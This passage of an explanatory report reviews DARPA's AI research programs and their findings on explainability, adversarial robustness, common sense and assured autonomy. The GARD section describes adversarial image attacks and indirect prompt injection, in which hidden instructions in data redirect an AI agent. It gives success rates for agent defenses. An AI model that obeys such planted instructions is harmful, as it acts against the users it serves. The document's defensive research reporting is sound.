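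DARPA's budget priorities were also changing. For fiscal year 2023 it requested $883 million for microelectronics, more than twice its request for AI. The AI request was about 10% of the agency's $4.1 billion total, slightly less than the 12% implied by Walker's announcement. NITRD recorded a proposed $44 million cut in DARPA's AI research, because several programs were winding down, and gave fiscal year 2024 as the end of AI Next.

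By 2023, DARPA estimated that about 70% of its programs involved AI "in some way or another", up from about a third in 2018. The use of AI probably did spread, but DARPA's wording could include programs in which AI played only a small part. The number of programs aimed at advancing AI itself grew more slowly, from over 20 in 2018 to over 30.

### AI Forward and later priorities

The successor to AI Next was a much smaller initiative called AI Forward. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* explains that it concentrated on making AI trustworthy, through research in three areas:

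- Foundational theory would establish what AI can do and where the limits of a particular system lie.
- AI engineering would find ways to build systems that work as predictably in the real world as in the laboratory.
- Human-AI teaming would make systems better teammates for people with different backgrounds.

AI Forward began in the summer of 2023 with two workshops for about 200 participants from companies, universities and government. Kathleen Fisher, the director of the Information Innovation Office, described the workshops in DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023). Government AI experts selected the participants from written applications, and Fisher turned away people who only wanted to watch. The participants wrote ideas on sticky notes, grouped them, and then questioned whether the most popular ones were possible. They narrowed about 800 ideas to 35, which they developed into three-page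 papers and ten-minute videos.

Human-AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, was one of the three most popular technical themes. It included formal ways of describing a person's intentions and systems that recognize those intentions. The second was how to characterize social norms, values and human qualities such as creativity. The third was how to detect and defend against attempts to use people's values as a weapon.

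Several of the ideas addressed overreliance on AI. One group would deliberately add friction, so that people would think through an AI system's answer instead of accepting it because it sounded confident. Another would enable systems to reason about their own strengths and weaknesses, much like the self-monitoring Highnam had wanted in 2019.

DARPA used the workshop papers to choose topics for three new AIE Opportunities, one more than it had planned. Program managers could also draw on the papers for larger programs. DARPA's main goal, contextual reasoning, had hardly changed since 2018.

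Some of the same concerns appear in federal plans for fiscal year 2026. NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* names DARPA among the agencies that report AI research and sets priorities for all of them, including protecting AI systems from attack and making them easier to interpret, control and steer. The plans also call for research that complements what industry already funds, much as Walker had proposed at D60.

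## What did the research programs find?

Four of DARPA's programs closely match what Walker asked for in 2018. Explainable AI focused on systems that give reasons for their answers, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) on deliberate attacks, Machine Common Sense on everyday reasoning, and Assured Autonomy on safety guarantees. DARPA had begun Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy before D60, so it would probably have obtained their results without the AI Next campaign. Most of the public evidence on all four programs comes from DARPA or teams it paid.

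### Explainable AI

DARPA launched Explainable AI in May 2017 as a four-year program to find out whether machine learning systems could explain their decisions to users and still perform well. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the most accurate methods, such as deep neural networks, were often the hardest to explain. Decision trees, which split a problem into a series of simple questions, were easy to follow but less accurate.

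Eleven teams built explainable systems, using three general approaches:

- Some changed neural networks so that they learned features people could understand, or added a second network to put explanations into words.
- Some used models with a readable structure, such as a map of causes and effects.
- Some treated a finished system as a black box. They varied its inputs, watched how its outputs changed, and built a simpler model that behaved in roughly the same way.

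The teams had two kinds of user in mind, an intelligence analyst who had to decide which of a system's finds to report and an operator who had to decide which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. A separate team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the official evaluator, but in the first phase it mainly supplied a framework, and the teams ran their own experiments.

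DARPA judged an AI system's explanations by whether users were satisfied, could predict what the system would do, did their task better, and trusted the system only when they should. Experimenters compared systems that gave full explanations with systems that gave partial ones or none.

About 12,700 people took part in the XAI program's experiments, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, who managed the program in its last years. Researchers guided 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the rest worked unsupervised. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. They could make performance worse if they took too much mental effort to interpret. The slides do not give the size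 of these effects.

The slides give more detail on some individual projects. In one, radiologists saw example images chosen to teach them how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. Another project used explanation methods to improve accuracy by checking whether a network was relying on the same kind of visual evidence as in its training. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on pictures of aircraft.

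*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) is the most informative account of a single team's work. In the main experiment, people played a small version of the strategy game StarCraft II and chose when to use an AI helper. The researchers had designed the helper to fail in about a third of the rounds. For example, it might stop attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers.

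Players who had studied the explanations performed better and used the helper more selectively. Some lured enemies out of the bottom left so that the helper would keep working. The team found no evidence of a significant improvement when players used the helper without explanations. However, the researchers had planted faults that followed a clear rule, and the faults of a real system may be much harder to describe.

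Some players rejected correct explanations because no human would fail in that way. Others treated the helper like a person and said it was "scared of the big enemies".

The same team had earlier trained an agent to play the Atari game Amidar. The agent appeared to dodge enemies skillfully, but the researchers could not find a consistent answer to what it would have done if an enemy had been absent. They then removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, and the agent's score plummeted. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations without learning a general rule. Druce and colleagues compared it to an actor who leaves the room only because the script says so.

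In a related experiment, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) found that explanations significantly increased users' trust. Greater trust is a weaker result than better performance, since people can trust a system too much.

Outside assessments of explanation methods have been less favorable. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes researchers' work with experts on detecting online fraud and matching scientific papers with reviewers. Popular general-purpose methods did not improve people's performance in either case. The researchers did not test DARPA's systems, but their findings fit Turek's point that explanations help only under certain conditions.

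A review of the field, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), reports similar findings. In one study it describes, people and AI together did better than the AI alone, but explanations helped no more than showing how confident the AI was. It also cites a 2024 survey that found inconsistent results across user studies. Turek told CSIS in 2024 that a lot of work remained, and that he would like to understand in detail why a large language model behaves as it does.

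### GARD

The Amidar agent failed because its surroundings had changed slightly. In an adversarial attack, like the one on Launchbury's panda picture, someone deliberately makes such a change. An attacker who knows a network's calculations can work out which tiny changes to an image will push the answer furthest in the wrong direction.

Attackers can also alter real objects. Turek described a specially designed sticker that makes a system mistake a tank for a school bus. When DARPA announced GARD in February 2019, it cited an altered stop sign that a system had read as a 45 mph speed limit.

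DARPA wanted to know whether a defense could withstand broad categories of attack, since existing defenses usually worked only against the attack their designers had in mind. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) quotes the agency describing the field as "increasingly pessimistic" because defenses seemed harder to develop than attacks. The teams were to work on theory, new defenses and better ways of testing them. One team, led by Intel and Georgia Tech, announced in April 2020 that it had been selected for a four-year effort (Intel, 2020).

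The best-documented results are the testing tools, which DARPA (2021) released to the public:

- Armory is a virtual testbed in which researchers can try a defense against known attacks, change the scenario and repeat the test.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library of attacks and defenses. It existed before GARD, and the program extended it.
- APRICOT is a set of images for studying physical patches, like the sticker on the tank.
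- Google's Self-Study repository contains defenses with known flaws, so that researchers can practice finding them.

Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, took the idea of open testing from cryptography, where people trust a method after others have tried and failed to break it. DARPA noted that developers often believed a defense worked against many attacks, only to find that a minor variation defeated it.

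It is much less clear how well GARD's own defenses worked. Turek called them "state-of-the-art" in March 2024, but DARPA does not seem to have published program-wide scores showing how they held up once attackers adapted to them, and there appears to be no outside assessment of the whole program.

By then DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which helps the rest of the department adopt AI. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the office could customize the tools for military use. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending. The transfer shows that DARPA found a user for the tools, but not that they made any military system safer.

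The problem has since spread to AI agents that read emails, web pages or databases while they work. In an "indirect prompt injection", an attacker hides instructions in this material and the agent follows them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper on Google's Gemini models, criticizes much of the academic work on defenses for testing them with attacks that do not adapt to the defense. A real attacker who knows about a defense will look for a way around it.

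*CausalArmor* (2026) reports figures for an agent using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, tested against an attacker who could read the agent's conversation with the user and plant tailored instructions in the database.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 74% |
| Repeat Prompt, a reminder of the user's request | 73% | 65% |
| PiGuard, a classifier that looks for attacks | 6% | 55% |
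| CausalArmor, the paper's own defense | 4% | 71% |

PiGuard stopped most attacks but also made the agent much less useful. CausalArmor avoided most of this loss of usefulness, although responses took about 38% longer than with no defense. CausalArmor's developers ran the test, and the attacker tailored instructions to the conversation but may not have studied the defense and optimized against it. The result shows that good defenses are possible, but it does not guarantee robustness, which is the goal in GARD's name.

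### Machine Common Sense

Unlike Explainable AI, Machine Common Sense was a product of the campaign. Gunning's *Machine Common Sense* (2018) set out the concept five weeks after D60, and Defense One's *DARPA wants AI with common sense* (2018) described it as part of AI Next. Gunning made almost the same complaint as Walker, that developers had to train or program a system carefully for every situation. He wanted to find out how a machine could acquire the background knowledge that people use without noticing.

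DARPA funded the teams from 2019. They followed two approaches, which I-Connect007 outlined in a report on the program's launch. One was to build models that learn from experience, as young children do. The other was to collect common knowledge from the web and test it with questions in words and pictures.

For the first approach, DARPA chose three areas that infants begin to understand before they can talk: objects, agents and places. An infant knows, for instance, that a solid object does not vanish and that a person reaching for a toy probably wants it. Moore, Oakes and colleagues (2022), the program's evaluation team, adapted methods from experimental psychology to test machines for the same knowledge.

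Infants cannot answer questions, so psychologists usually show them pairs of scenes and measure how long they look at each. If infants look longer at a ball that passes through a wall than at one that stops, they probably did not expect the ball to pass through. Researchers can test a computer model in a similar way by having it rate how surprising each scene is. Because the two scenes are otherwise nearly identical, the model is less likely to pass by picking up an irrelevant visual pattern.

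With funding from the program, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues gave such tests to infants and neural networks (*Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, 2023). The infants saw simple animated figures moving toward objects. They expected a figure to keep pursuing the same object, even after the object had moved, and to take an efficient route. The neural networks did not match the infants' knowledge.

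Researchers at IBM, MIT and Harvard developed another set of tests of this kind. They tried a neural network and a model that infers an agent's likely goals from its actions. IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and Harvard release “Common Sense AI” dataset at ICML 2021* (2021) concluded that, to reach human level, a model would need some representation of how agents plan and core knowledge of objects and physics, either learned or built in. This left open the main dispute about the third wave, which is whether a general learning method would be enough.

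DARPA (2022) also reported progress with robots trained only in simulation. This was useful for robotics because physical training is slow and expensive. However, a robot can move well without understanding what another agent wants.

DARPA does not seem to have published an overall score for the program. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute later hosted a talk billed as a "post-mortem evaluation", *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*. Moore also discussed the program in *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?*, an episode of the podcast Human Centered. Its introduction contrasts language models with babies, who can generalize to new situations without words or further training. Both are useful sources, but Moore worked on the program's evaluation, and no separate outside assessment seems to exist.

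The program's approach of learning from text looks more promising than it did in 2018, now that language models can answer questions like Everett's. It is harder to judge how these models would do on the infant tests, which contain no words. A model that answers written questions well might still fail them, and there appear to be no public results showing how the strongest models of 2026 perform on them.

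### Assured Autonomy

In 2017, DARPA invited proposals for Assured Autonomy, a program to find out how engineers could guarantee the safety of a vehicle when some of its software had learned its behavior from data.

Aviation shows why this is difficult. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that aircraft software must do what its requirements specify and nothing else. Engineers normally trace each part of the code to a requirement and check that their tests run all of it. But the numbers inside a neural network do not correspond to any requirement, and a few tests may run all of its code without revealing how it will react to a new image.

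Cofer's team, in which Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, did not try to prove that the network was always right. It put the network inside a system of simpler software that could overrule it. The team demonstrated this on an experimental Boeing system that steers a plane along a runway:

1. A neural network examines camera images and estimates how far the plane is from the centerline. The steering depends on this estimate.
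2. Three monitors estimate the same distance by other means, using GPS, conventional image processing and motion sensors.
3. A selector chooses the monitor with the highest confidence.
4. A contingency manager considers where the plane is and where it would come to a stop. It then orders normal speed, a slower speed or a halt.
5. Another monitor checks whether the current images resemble the network's training data. If they do, the plane can recover from a temporary slowdown or halt.

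The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a mathematical proof that both components met the specifications. The network could still make surprising mistakes, but the rest of the system should stop the plane before it left the runway.

To test this, the team deliberately trained a network badly, using only images taken in the morning, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors detected the danger and intervened. They also intervened when a network trained on afternoon images ran at noon. Walker worried about this kind of failure in unfamiliar conditions, and the engineers handled it without giving the network any contextual reasoning.

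The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the sensors and monitors, and Cofer asked whether engineers could always build monitors and backups that were easier to verify than the network itself. The problem is also easier for a plane on a runway, because it can stop.

Other researchers improved the network directly. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) generated many runway scenarios in a flight simulator to find cases where Boeing's system failed. They used the results to retrain the network, which eliminated several types of failure.

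Avoiding another aircraft in flight is a harder problem. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) trained a neural network on about a million simulated encounters to steer a plane around another and return it to its route. The network succeeded in 98% of more than 10,000 random test encounters, and most of the failures began with the planes already too close together. The researchers also demonstrated the system on a Cessna Caravan in Washington State in 2021.

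A failure rate of 2% is far too high for an aircraft, and the test was easier than flying in real traffic. There was only one other plane, it never changed course in response, and the system had perfect information about that plane's position and speed. Osipychev and colleagues said that the network should not operate without a safety monitor.

Collins Aerospace built one that predicted the paths of both planes, compared the network's plan with one from a conventional backup planner, and selected which to follow. Engineers also used a mathematical verification tool to examine the network's behavior over whole ranges of inputs. Cofer (2023) reports in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the network always turned away from a plane flying dangerously close in the same direction, but in some cases did not turn away when an approaching plane was at the minimum distance. Verification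 was useful even though the network failed it, because engineers could not have learned where the danger was from a 98% success rate.

Cofer thought that regulators could soon approve simple networks with a few well-defined inputs. Complex networks, including most that interpret images, could not yet meet the strictest requirements. All of these results come from people who worked on the program or received its funding, and there seems to be no outside assessment of Assured Autonomy as a whole.

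Regulators are still working out the rules. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports that Boeing has tested machine learning systems for taxiing and runway safety with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, to help establish what should have to be proved about such systems. *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration was still finalizing its certification standards for systems that detect and avoid other aircraft. Those standards also cover conventional software, so the difficulty of verifying neural networks is not the only reason for the delay.
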